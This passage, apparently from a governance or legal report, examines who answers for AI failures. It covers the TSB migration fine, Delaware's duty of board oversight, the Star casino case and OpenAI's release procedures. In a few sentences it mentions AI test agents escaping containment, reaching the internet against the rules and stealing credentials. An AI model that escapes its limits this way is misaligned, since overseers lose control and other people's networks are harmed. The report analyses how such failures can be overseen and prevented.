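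The FCA met the committee's deadline but only part of its request. A head of technology cannot learn from examples of sensible conduct how much testing is enough before she lets a model hold customers' payments. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October publication "shines little light on regulatory expectations". The law firm Ropes & Gray still expects guidance of this kind to become an important reference point for compliance teams and boards. An FCA investigator would presumably ask a senior manager why she ignored a published example of poor practice that matched her case.

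The question now matters to many financial firms. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that, in a survey the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October, 86% of 196 respondents used AI, and 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents. Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, and the participants do not represent the whole sector.

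Neither country's regime makes an executive at OpenAI or Anthropic answerable for a model that a bank uses. The British Treasury can bring important suppliers under the financial regulators' oversight by designating them "critical third parties". In April it expected to make its first decisions during 2026. Designation places duties on the supplier as a company. The named manager who answers for the model therefore works at the bank, even though the people who know most about the model do not.

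### A failed migration at TSB

Regulators have already dealt with a senior manager who depended on a supplier's knowledge. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its data to a new computer platform over a weekend. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed almost at once, and all 550 branches had problems. TSB took more than six months to restore normal service for some customers and paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. The PRA and the FCA fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022.

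In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) describes this as the first enforcement action under the conduct rules for senior managers. The PRA reduced the fine from £116,600 to £81,620 because he settled.

The platform came from SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB. SABIS relied on its own suppliers, which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) calls fourth parties. The technical faults were mainly in configuration, capacity and code, and the PRA did not claim that Abarca had caused them himself. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), his statement of responsibilities made him responsible for designing and managing the migration. He shared responsibility for outsourcing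 with another senior manager, but their duties were explicitly divided, and his included the relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

Most of the case concerns what Abarca accepted as proof that SABIS was ready. On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the migration, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident in the platform, but it did not finish some of the tests until 17 April. The letter also relied on confirmations from the fourth parties, some of which SABIS had yet to receive. The PRA considered these confirmations, which contained caveats, to be partly statements of good intention. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically.

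In one paragraph of a memorandum recommending the migration, he then assured the bank that SABIS was ready and that its confirmation was reliable. He did not attach the letter, and it was not in the board's papers. The directors therefore saw his conclusion but not the caveats and unfinished tests that might have led them to question it.

TSB had moved a few services to the new platform in advance and had problems each time, yet Abarca did not make sure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS's ability to do the rest. The Bank of England faulted him for this, for not obtaining enough assurance that the supplier was ready, and for not properly considering whether to investigate further before he reassured the board.

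The PRA credited Abarca with helping to postpone the original migration date of November 2017, and it accepted that he had always believed TSB would migrate only when ready. It still concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position. No tribunal tested this reasoning, because Abarca settled, but it is still the most detailed guide to what British regulators expect of an executive who relies on someone else's technology.

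### The same reasoning applied to a frontier model

Suppose a bank screens payments for fraud using a software company's service, which runs on a developer's frontier model. The software company is in SABIS's position, and the developer is a fourth party. The bank's head of operations is the accountable executive. One Friday the developer updates the model, and the service starts holding thousands of legitimate salary payments.

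The investigators would first ask what she had relied on. If she had only the software company's letter and the developer's published safety report, her position would be uncomfortably close to Abarca's. A developer tests a model for general dangers but usually not on a particular bank's payments. Its report may cover an earlier version of the model, and statements about future safeguards are expectations, much like those in the SABIS letter. In October the FCA criticised firms that had accepted AI suppliers' assurances without testing them.

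She would also need to show that the bank had reassessed the service over time. TSB had reason to do so after its troubled early moves. Her bank might have reason to if an earlier update had changed the model's answers, or if wrongly held payments had risen during a pilot. One firm in the FCA's examples had to redesign a product because the model it relied on was retired, so a model's replacement is foreseeable and a reasonable manager prepares for it.

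Finally, the investigators would read what she told the board. An honest paper would include the supplier's evidence and its caveats, list the tests the bank had run itself, and describe what would happen to payments without the model.

The comparison with TSB is imperfect because TSB was a large customer of a sister company that was building a platform for it, and could have insisted on seeing test results. An ordinary bank cannot make a developer give it access to its internal work, and the developer may be unable to explain why the model held a particular payment. But the bank can test the service on its own past payments, limit what the model may do, keep an older screening system running, or decide not to buy. If the senior manager can get little assurance about a supplier, it is reasonable to give that supplier's model less power.

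Time also changes what counts as reasonable, because the less time a manager has to respond, the more her defence depends on steps she took months before. Abarca had more than two years to prepare, while the head of operations may have twenty minutes before the salary payments miss their deadline. A sensible regulator wouldn't expect her to commission a study in that time, but would ask why the bank had no tested way to switch the model off, and who on duty that Friday could have used one.

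### The argument for naming one person

The case for such regimes rests on a few premises, each of which has critics. A firm will stop or correct a dangerous activity in time only if someone has the authority to do it, the information to see that it is necessary, and a motive to act even when acting has drawbacks. In a large organisation, these tend to end up with different people. A firm should therefore name somebody in advance and make sure that this person has all three.

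When many people contribute to a decision, holding one of them responsible can look arbitrary, and this criticism has some force in TSB's case. The bank's executive committee and board also took part in the decision to migrate, yet Abarca is the only individual the regulators are known to have fined over it. A defender of the regime would reply that it never makes one person responsible for everything. Each senior manager has a separate area, the firm remains liable as a whole, and the PRA punished Abarca for his own acts, chiefly his reliance on the letter. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* makes the same observation and leaves open whether regulators would hold a senior manager liable for the failings of subordinates.

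A harder objection is that a firm can name someone who has no real power. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, introduced the phrase "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in these cases the human takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice handling after years of automated flight. Public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

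In a bank, the person most likely to be blamed for an AI system's mistake is a junior employee who approves its recommendations all day. The FCA warns that such review can become a box-ticking exercise and give firms false comfort, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Senior manager regimes give that employee some protection, because under them the regulator directs its questions to the executive who designed the employee's job.

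But an executive can also take the blame for failures they had little control over. Security chiefs often complain that they answer for breaches while other departments control budgets, old software and release dates. Their fears grew in 2023, when the American securities regulator sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, over statements about the company's security before a large Russian hacking campaign. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the regulator dropped the rest in 2025, after Brown had been a defendant for two years.

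The reply is to hold executives responsible only for decisions they have the authority to make. An executive who answers for a model's safety needs the authority to stop it, and her statement of responsibilities should list what she does not control as carefully as what she does. If the head of sales can overrule her, he should answer for the result. This works only if she can refuse the post without these terms, and a candidate for a first executive job may not feel able to.

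Nobody fully understands a frontier model, so critics ask what a named executive can be expected to know. The FCA expects executives to know enough to oversee and challenge, which is a defensible standard for most decisions. An executive who does not know how a network represents fraud can still ask which systems an agent can reach, which tests it failed and how long the bank can manage without it. Abarca could have avoided his mistakes without deep technical knowledge, by noticing that a letter about readiness described unfinished tests.

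Naming one executive can also make the information she receives worse. If she fears punishment for what she knew, she has a reason not to ask, and staff who depend on her may keep bad news to themselves. The British standard partly deals with the first problem because it covers what she ought to have known, but it does less about the second. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, many chief executives have their subordinates sign certificates of their own before the chief executive signs the company's. This can force a divisional manager to check his figures properly, but it can also lead everyone to rely on the person below, as SABIS relied on the fourth parties and Abarca on SABIS.

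A personal penalty gives an executive a reason to delay a profitable launch, but it may also make her defensive. She might collect opinions to protect herself, refuse a useful AI defence because she wouldn't be fined for keeping the old system, or disconnect a service over a minor alarm. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of psychological experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People considered the evidence more self-critically when they learned, before forming a view, that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience. They also had to be unaware of the audience's opinion and know that it cared about how they reached their judgement. People who learned they were accountable after committing to a view mostly looked for ways to justify it.

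On this evidence, the timing of the British regime is right, because a manager knows from her first day that she may be questioned. Under the reasonable-steps standard, she is judged on her process as well as the outcome. However, regulators investigate system failures far more often than unnecessary shutdowns. Her incentives will therefore favour caution unless the firm's own board also asks about unnecessary shutdowns and missed benefits, and treats a well-reasoned false alarm as good work. Some extra caution may be welcome with frontier AI, provided it means limiting the model rather than commissioning more paperwork.

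### The "rogue agent"

Calling an AI system "rogue" suggests that nobody in management was responsible. A rogue employee breaks the firm's rules for his own purposes, so using the word for an AI system implies that the company had set proper limits and the software defied them.

Air Canada tried a similar defence. Its website chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the matter to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this. It found Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

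The word has reasonable uses. An investigator has to distinguish the attack on Hugging Face from a break-in that an employee ordered. Engineers also need a term for a system that acts outside its instructions. If nobody could have foreseen a behaviour, a manager may well have taken all reasonable steps.

In the OpenAI case, though, the word "rogue" leaves out most of what an accountability forum would want to discuss. People chose how to set up the tests, whether to continue them in June and whether to restart them in July. The security commentary that described the breach as a failure of incident response was more useful because it focused on something managers are responsible for, rather than on the agent's character. Surprise also becomes a weaker defence with each warning. An agent's first escape through a package server might be unforeseeable, but after a team has seen it happen, whoever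 was responsible for that server is answerable for the next escape.

### What studies have found

The PRA evaluated the British regime in 2020 using surveys and interviews of firms and evidence from its own supervisors. More than nine in ten of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own supervisor and there was no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime. Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh of Macquarie University interviewed people with experience of Australia's previous banking regime. The researchers reported clearer responsibilities and more diligent risk management, but these findings also rely on participants' own descriptions.

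Enforcement figures are also inconclusive. In April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, and Macfarlanes expected more fines within two years. Few investigations have since ended in a published penalty under the senior managers' rules. This could mean that managers behave better, that it is hard to prove a manager failed to take reasonable steps, or that regulators prefer to fine companies.

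Research on Sarbanes-Oxley has stronger designs but measures something narrower. In the summer of 2002 the American securities regulator ordered the chiefs of nearly 950 large companies to swear to their accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) compared companies that certified on time with those that did not, and found no significant difference in how their share prices and trading reacted. Beverly Hirtle (2006) studied the 42 bank holding companies under the same order and found that their share prices rose around certification. Banks' accounts are harder for outsiders to judge, so investors may learn more from a personal signature. An AI developer's internal safety work is harder still to judge from outside, so Hirtle's result is the more relevant one, although it shows only that investors valued the signature, not that the accounts became more truthful.

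Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) followed listed American companies from 1987 to 2005 and estimated how much managers made profits look better by stretching accounting estimates or by changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Manipulation of estimates rose until 2002, then fell after the Act while manipulation through business decisions increased. The Act coincided with the Enron scandal and several other reforms, so the change can't be attributed to the certificates alone. The pattern still suggests that some managers moved to methods that auditors and courts find harder to challenge. For a developer, a comparable move would be to keep a risky model in internal deployment.

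The clearest evidence that personal liability changes decisions comes from New England banks. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) studied the years 1867 to 1880, when bankers could lose their own wealth if a bank failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect, so bankers who married later had less to lose than otherwise similar colleagues. Their banks borrowed more, were more likely to roll over bad loans, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s.

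If their bank failed, those bankers stood to lose a large part of a family's fortune soon afterwards. Abarca paid £81,620 five years after the migration, about one six-hundredth of the bank's fine. Australia's deferred pay is closer to the older arrangement, because the firm still holds the money when the failure is discovered.

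## What company law demands of boards

The British and Australian regimes cover only financial firms, but company law applies to AI developers too. Directors owe duties to their company, and if they neglect those duties, shareholders or, in some countries, a regulator can take them to court. Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which decides company disputes, has therefore shaped much of the American law on what a board must try to find out.

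### The duty of oversight

Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees, paid doctors for research and advice. Some of these doctors also sent it patients, and federal law forbids paying for referrals of patients on public insurance. In 1994 prosecutors charged Caremark with breaking this law, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff involved. Caremark later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid a total of about $250 million to the government and others.

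In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage". Chancellor Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, refused to read this as permission to wait for trouble. He held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that gives managers and the board timely, accurate information about whether the company obeys the law and how the business is doing. He left the level of detail to the directors' judgement and accepted that no system would catch every violation.

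He thought Caremark's directors had met this duty of oversight, because the company had an internal audit plan and an ethics committee, and experts had told the board that the contracts were lawful. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" to oversee the company would have made them liable.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways to breach it. Directors can fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or they can set up a system and then consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring a serious warning. The shareholders in that case lost because the board had put procedures in place and received regular reports, even though the bank had paid $50 million after employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering.

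Either breach requires bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for even gross carelessness, but not for bad faith, and most large companies have such a clause. Shareholders who want damages therefore have to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their job, which is much harder than showing that they did it poorly.

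Allen defended the high bar by arguing that it makes qualified people more willing to join boards. He also thought judges and juries were poorly equipped to second-guess business decisions. Procedural rules make it even harder to hold directors liable. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company. The board normally decides whether the company should sue, so shareholders must first show, with specific facts, that too many directors cannot make that decision impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders must show this before they can question witnesses, so they rely largely on records obtained from the company.

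### Risks central to the business

Few shareholders got past this stage before 2019. That year Chief Justice Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had infected customers with listeria. Three people died, and the company had to stop production at every plant. Blue Bell had received ten positive tests for listeria in 2014 alone. Going by the company's own records, the complaint alleged that:

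- no board committee dealt with food safety;
- no rule required managers to report to the board about it;
- the board had no schedule for considering it, such as every quarter or half-year;
- managers received alarming test results, and the minutes do not show that they told the board;
- managers did pass on favourable news, such as a good result from an outside audit;
- the minutes contain no sign of regular discussion.

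The directors replied that regulators inspected the plants, that the company had safety manuals, and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. Strine answered that managers at any company will mention operations to the board, so the duty would mean nothing if that were enough. The company's compliance with regulators' rules showed only what managers had done. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" to a company that sold almost nothing but ice cream, and its board had apparently made no effort to stay informed about it.

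Two years later Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, applied this reasoning to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, new software had pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Boeing's own analysis had found that the result would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to recognise and counter the software. The records contained no sign that anyone had told the directors about this finding.

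Boeing's chief executive did not write to the board about the first crash until a week after it happened, and he treated it as a public relations problem. The board's first call about the crash was optional for directors. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay an investigation, and the second crash followed in March. They first set aside time for aircraft safety in April, after the authorities had grounded the fleet. Boeing's lawyers pointed to factory visits and to slides that called safety an "enduring value", but Zurn found that the visits and presentations had been about production schedules and revenue. After the second crash, one director proposed by email that the board spend a whole meeting on quality. Zurn took his emails as confirmation that directors knew the board should have had ways to receive safety information.

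Zurn warned against treating the Blue Bell findings as a checklist, because boards may design their own systems. Still, the two rulings make the minimum fairly clear. Some group of directors must be in charge of the risk, managers must be required to report on it, and the reports must include bad news.

At a developer that sells little besides access to its models, a court would probably consider model safety as central as food safety was to Blue Bell. Both judges also stressed that regulators oversaw the risk, and laws such as California's now provide some oversight of frontier models. The case for treating model safety as central is weaker at a company such as Google, where models are one important business among several, and weaker still at a retailer that uses a model to answer customers. A published safety report would be a weak defence for the directors, because it shows what the company's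 managers did rather than what the board did.

### Officers

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the chancery court extended the duty of oversight to officers, meaning a company's senior executives. Shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own areas and report serious warnings upwards. The chief executive's area is the whole company. Shareholders must still show that the officer acted in bad faith.

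A developer's security executive who learned that test agents had reached the internet, and deliberately told nobody, could be in breach of duty. The engineers who first noticed it would probably not be, because they are not officers. Suing an officer is also difficult. In the 2021 Boeing case, Zurn dismissed the claims against the officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to bring those claims itself.

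### Boeing returns to court

Boeing's directors settled a shareholder lawsuit in 2021 for $237.5 million. As part of the settlement, the company created a board committee for aerospace safety, required regular reports to it, and agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and had not put them back or recorded the removal. Shareholders sued again, and the case went to the same judge.

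This time, in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit. The directors had discussed safety at every board meeting. The new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and met again within a day of the accident. The shareholders argued that dozens of the reports the directors received were red flags, meaning warnings so serious that ignoring them showed bad faith.

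Zurn rejected the argument for several reasons. Many reports concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce. Courts let directors weigh such risks but give them no discretion to break the law. Some reports mentioned letters from the aviation regulator but not their subject. Others described problems unrelated to the missing bolts, and a red flag has to resemble the harm that follows.

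The most debatable part of the ruling concerns workers who wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. Managers told the board about this in 2022 and again in 2023, when they admitted that their efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn did not consider this a red flag, because managers were working on the problem and had not asked the board to act. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) emphasises that the records showed an engaged board. Under the ruling, a board can also hear about a failing in two successive years and see little progress without breaking the law.

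### The Star casino case

In Australia, directors and officers can breach their duty of care without acting in bad faith. Section 180(1) of the Corporations Act says they must act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person holding the same office in a company in the same circumstances. ASIC, the corporate regulator, can sue over a breach and seek penalties, so enforcement does not depend on shareholders.

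In *ASIC v Bekier*, Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, sued eleven former directors and executives of Star Entertainment, a casino company, over Star's dealings with its main bank and with junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to casinos and can bring criminal money with them. Justice Michael Lee ruled in March 2026. According to *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026), Lee found that the former chief executive, Matt Bekier, had breached his duty in four of the seven instances ASIC alleged. ASIC proved all three of its claims against Paula Martin, the general counsel and company secretary. Two other executives had admitted liability and settled. ASIC failed to prove any part of its case against the former chairman and the other six non-executive directors, who were board members but not employees.

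Bekier has to pay 700,000 Australian dollars and Martin 400,000, as Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues (2026) report in *ASIC v Bekier*. The court also banned Bekier from managing companies for six years and Martin for seven.

The outcome depended largely on what reached the board. ASIC said that the executives had kept important information about money laundering from the directors, and that the directors had overlooked red flags in what they did receive. The judge acknowledged the tension between these claims, according to JD Supra's *The Star Decision*. He assessed the directors on the information reasonably available to them at the time. HopgoodGanim's *High stakes governance* adds that board papers must make clear how serious a risk is. An executive at an AI developer who put a failed containment test in an appendix would be taking a personal risk, even if the appendix was entirely accurate.

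This should not reassure directors too much. LSJ, a law society's journal, writes that the non-executives escaped narrowly and that the judge criticised their weak scrutiny. They could rely on managers only until there were obvious warning signs, and then they had to ask harder questions. According to the lawyers Seah and Marazita, having too much to read is no excuse, and courts may expect more care in high-risk industries. Frontier AI development would presumably count as a high-risk industry.

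### Informed decisions and blind reliance

The business judgment rule protects directors whose decisions turn out badly if they decided in good faith and through a rational process. Allen explained that a court satisfied with the process does not ask whether the decision was wrong, or even stupid. Directors do not need to be specialists, so a board with no computer scientists may approve a frontier model if it makes an honest effort to understand what it is approving.

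The classic example of a decision without this protection is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Trans Union's directors agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute presentation from the chief executive and had not seen the contract or any study of the company's value. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. It noted that no emergency had forced them to hurry, which implies that a board facing a real emergency may decide on less information. A developer that chose its own launch date would struggle to argue that the date created an emergency.

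Directors may also rely on information from others. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, its officers, and experts whom the company has chosen with care. Australian law presumes that reliance on staff or advisers was reasonable if the director acted in good faith and assessed the information independently. In both places, directors lose this protection if they accept a statement they have good reason to doubt.

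These provisions predate AI systems that can summarise a thousand pages of board papers in a minute. Ashurst concludes from the Star judgment that AI cannot replace genuine engagement with the papers, and that boards should use it openly and under formal policies. A summary can omit an important caveat, much as Abarca's memorandum did at TSB, and a director who reads only the summary cannot notice the omission. Delaware's protection for relying on expert advice covers advice from a "person", so a director who relied on a chatbot's opinion alone would have a weak claim to it. The director would be in a much better position if he used the tool to find passages and then read them, or if a named employee had checked its analysis and could answer questions about it.

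### Three boards

Suppose a developer based in Delaware releases a model that breaks into several customers' networks. The developer pays a large fine and heavy damages, and its shareholders sue the directors. The shareholders' chances of winning depend on what the board did beforehand.

If the board had never discussed model safety, the suit would probably survive a motion to dismiss, as the Blue Bell suit did. This prediction is fairly safe for a developer with one main product, and safer if managers had seen warnings and kept them from the board. It is much less certain that the directors would lose at trial, because the shareholders would have to prove allegations that the court had only assumed were true. In Australia, the directors would probably also be in breach of their duties. Star's non-executive directors could point to information that executives had kept from them, but this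 defence would be weak for directors who never asked for information. A court would still have to decide what a reasonable director of an AI developer does, and it has few examples to go by.

A Delaware suit would almost certainly fail if the board had required managers to send a summary of model safety every quarter, discussed the summaries and received bad news as well as good. Strine mentioned quarterly discussion as an example of a proper schedule. Shareholders could argue that quarterly reports are not the "timely" information Allen asked for, because an AI system can do damage in hours. They would probably lose, because courts let directors design the reporting system and ask only whether they made an honest attempt. The suit would be more likely to succeed if managers reported only when they chose to, and only on successes, as at Boeing before the crashes. An Australian court would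 examine the summaries more closely. If they concealed a serious problem, the executives who wrote them would be at greater legal risk than the directors.

The hardest case to predict is a board that received a serious warning and let the release go ahead. For example, outside testers might tell the directors on a Thursday that the model had repeatedly escaped from its test environment. The company releases it on the Monday, and it escapes again and causes harm. If the directors had questioned the testers, considered a delay, ordered extra restrictions and recorded their reasons, Delaware law would probably protect them despite their mistake, because courts presume that a board responded to a red flag in good faith. If they had moved to the next agenda item without responding, the shareholders would have a good case, because the warning described the harm that followed. A warning about a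 different danger, such as biological weapons, would not have supported that case.

The directors would be in the worst position if the testers had said that the release would break the law. Directors may not break the law for profit, even when they expect the profit to exceed the fine. Delaware's leading example is Massey Energy, a mining company that shareholders accused of deliberately ignoring safety laws to save money. Frontier AI laws therefore increase directors' legal exposure, because they turn some safety choices into legal questions. In Australia, the directors would have to show that they had informed themselves properly and rationally believed the release was in the company's interests. Directors who quickly approved the release after such a warning, without asking questions, would probably fail that test.

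### Suits over AI

Many shareholder suits about AI concern what companies told investors. In June 2025, for example, a shareholder sued Apple, alleging that it had overstated how soon it could add advanced AI to its assistant, Siri. These suits depend on whether a statement was misleading, and a company can lose one even if its board oversaw the technology well.

Court rulings on hacking are a better guide to how an oversight claim over frontier AI would go. Shareholders of SolarWinds sued its directors over the Russian hacking campaign, and the chancery court dismissed the suit in 2022. It reasoned that how much effort a company puts into stopping outside criminals is a business decision, unless a law prescribes particular defences. A year earlier it had dismissed a similar suit over guest data stolen from the hotel company Marriott, whose board had received reports of weak security.

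Directors of a user firm that falls victim to an AI-assisted attack can expect the same treatment. A bank's directors are somewhat more exposed, because banks have legal duties to keep their systems resilient. A developer whose agents attack someone else differs from SolarWinds because it is the source of the intrusion. But shareholders would still have to identify a law that the developer broke, and hacking statutes generally require intent.

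Shareholders would also have to show that the developer itself had suffered a loss. An oversight suit recovers the company's losses, so the owner of a damaged network gets nothing from it. If a developer's value keeps rising after an incident, its shareholders can claim little and so have little reason to sue.

### Does the threat change what boards do?

Critics of oversight liability can argue that it works too slowly. Blue Bell's tests began to come back positive in 2013, but Strine did not rule until 2019. A Delaware suit accusing directors of Meta, then called Facebook, of failing to protect users' privacy began in 2018 and settled on the second day of trial in July 2025. A developer could replace its models many times in seven years. Few claims reach trial, and when directors do settle, insurers usually pay, as they did for Boeing's directors. A director deciding on an imminent launch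 therefore has little reason to fear a judgment that will probably never come and that someone else would pay for.

Lawyers reply that the threat affects boards much earlier, through the agenda and the minutes. In the 2021 Boeing case, the court inferred that events in the directors' favour had not happened if the documents Boeing had produced did not show them. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) highlighted this inference and told boards to document their oversight in a form they could later give to shareholders. A board that follows this advice has to hold discussions it can record, and managers have to prepare material for them. Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect records in 2025, so shareholders can now usually obtain only formal board documents. This makes the minutes more important, but it also makes emails like the one from Boeing's director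 less likely to come to light.

Boeing is the best test of the reply because it went through the process twice. After the first suit, safety went from a marginal topic at board meetings to an item on every agenda, and the directors had experts and regular, detailed reports. The panel still came off, and an audit by the regulator afterwards found 97 alleged breaches of its requirements. Nobody can say how many accidents the reforms prevented, but they clearly changed the board's work more than the work in the factory.

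For a developer with no board-level reporting, even this would be an improvement. The 2026 ruling also removes one reason for directors to avoid asking for reports, because Zurn refused to let the volume of reporting count against the board. If every unfavourable report could later count as a red flag, directors would be safer receiving fewer of them.

Boeing's reforms also required that the board or its safety committee learn of serious incidents within 24 hours where practicable. A similar rule at OpenAI might have alerted the directors to the forbidden internet access in May, but it would have been far too slow to stop the theft of credentials on 11 July.

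## Who can approve or stop a model inside the AI companies

A board that learns of a serious incident within 24 hours can do little unless somebody in the company has the power to act on the news. AI developers mostly assign that power themselves, in safety policies they publish and can revise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight among the policies' common elements. The companies differ considerably in how clearly they specify who would halt development.

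### Five roles in one decision

Several people usually take part in a decision about a frontier model, but only some of them hold decision rights, meaning power over the outcome.

- Propose: the team asks for the release and supplies the test results.
- Advise: a group of specialists studies the results and recommends an answer, which nobody has to follow.
- Decide: one person or body gives the answer that staff then act on.
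- Veto: somebody else can stop or delay the release even though the decider has agreed to it.
- Be informed: a person hears of the decision and the reasons for it but cannot change it.

A veto is weaker than a right of approval. If a committee has to approve every release, no model is released until it does. If the committee has only a veto, the release goes ahead unless the committee objects in time, so the veto is little use to a committee that hears about releases late. A power to reverse decisions afterwards is weaker still, because reversing a release cannot undo an attack or recall copies of a published model.

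Permission to release a model differs from stop authority, which is the power to immediately halt a model, test, training run or service. A company can have an excellent release procedure but not have told the engineer on night duty whether she may end a run.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out most of the procedure. It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and the ability to speed up AI research. For each, OpenAI defines two thresholds. A model that makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier reaches the "High" threshold and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that opens a new kind of route to severe harm reaches the "Critical" threshold and needs safeguards even during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars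 in economic damage.

OpenAI staff test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different departments. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend other conditions. "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The framework defines that term as the chief executive or a person he designates.

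OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. Leadership appoints its members for one year at a time, picks its chair, and may decide without it. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a release by failing to give an opinion. This helps accountability, because the chief executive cannot later claim that a committee made the choice. But the people who advise him against a launch also depend on him for reappointment.

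The group has the final say on only one question, whether the framework applies to a model in unclear cases. This matters for internal deployment because the framework covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance what AI can do, and the group decides what counts as substantial when that is unclear. The framework also allows OpenAI to include a model that is still in development if it might pose a severe risk.

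It is less clear where testing fits in this procedure. The framework assigns roles "for each deployment", but OpenAI counts testing as research, which comes before deployment. The chief executive formally makes all final decisions under the framework, but he can't approve every test personally, and OpenAI has not published a list of who may approve one for him. The unnamed person who allowed the cyber tests to restart on 7 July 2026 may well have had the authority to do so, but a colleague could not have learned from the framework who held that authority.

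The framework has a fast track for urgent cases. Staff can ask the advisory group to deal with a report at once, and the group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership, but the framework sets no time limit. OpenAI added a much faster rule after the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot rule out within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is genuine. Staff far below the chief executive can therefore now stop work at OpenAI, while he keeps the power to release models. This is sensible because a mistaken release may be irreversible, while a mistaken stop only loses some research time.

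### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's four members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. Fortune (2024) wrote that this might attract scrutiny, since Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had just resigned and accused the company of neglecting safety for "shiny products". In August, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee. In September, Altman left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns had been dealt with.

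The committee's powers acquired a firmer basis in October 2025. A nonprofit had controlled OpenAI's business until then, and OpenAI wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as the interests of shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop it. They agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of campaigners and lawyers critical of the restructuring. The ones that matter most for decision rights are these:

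- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
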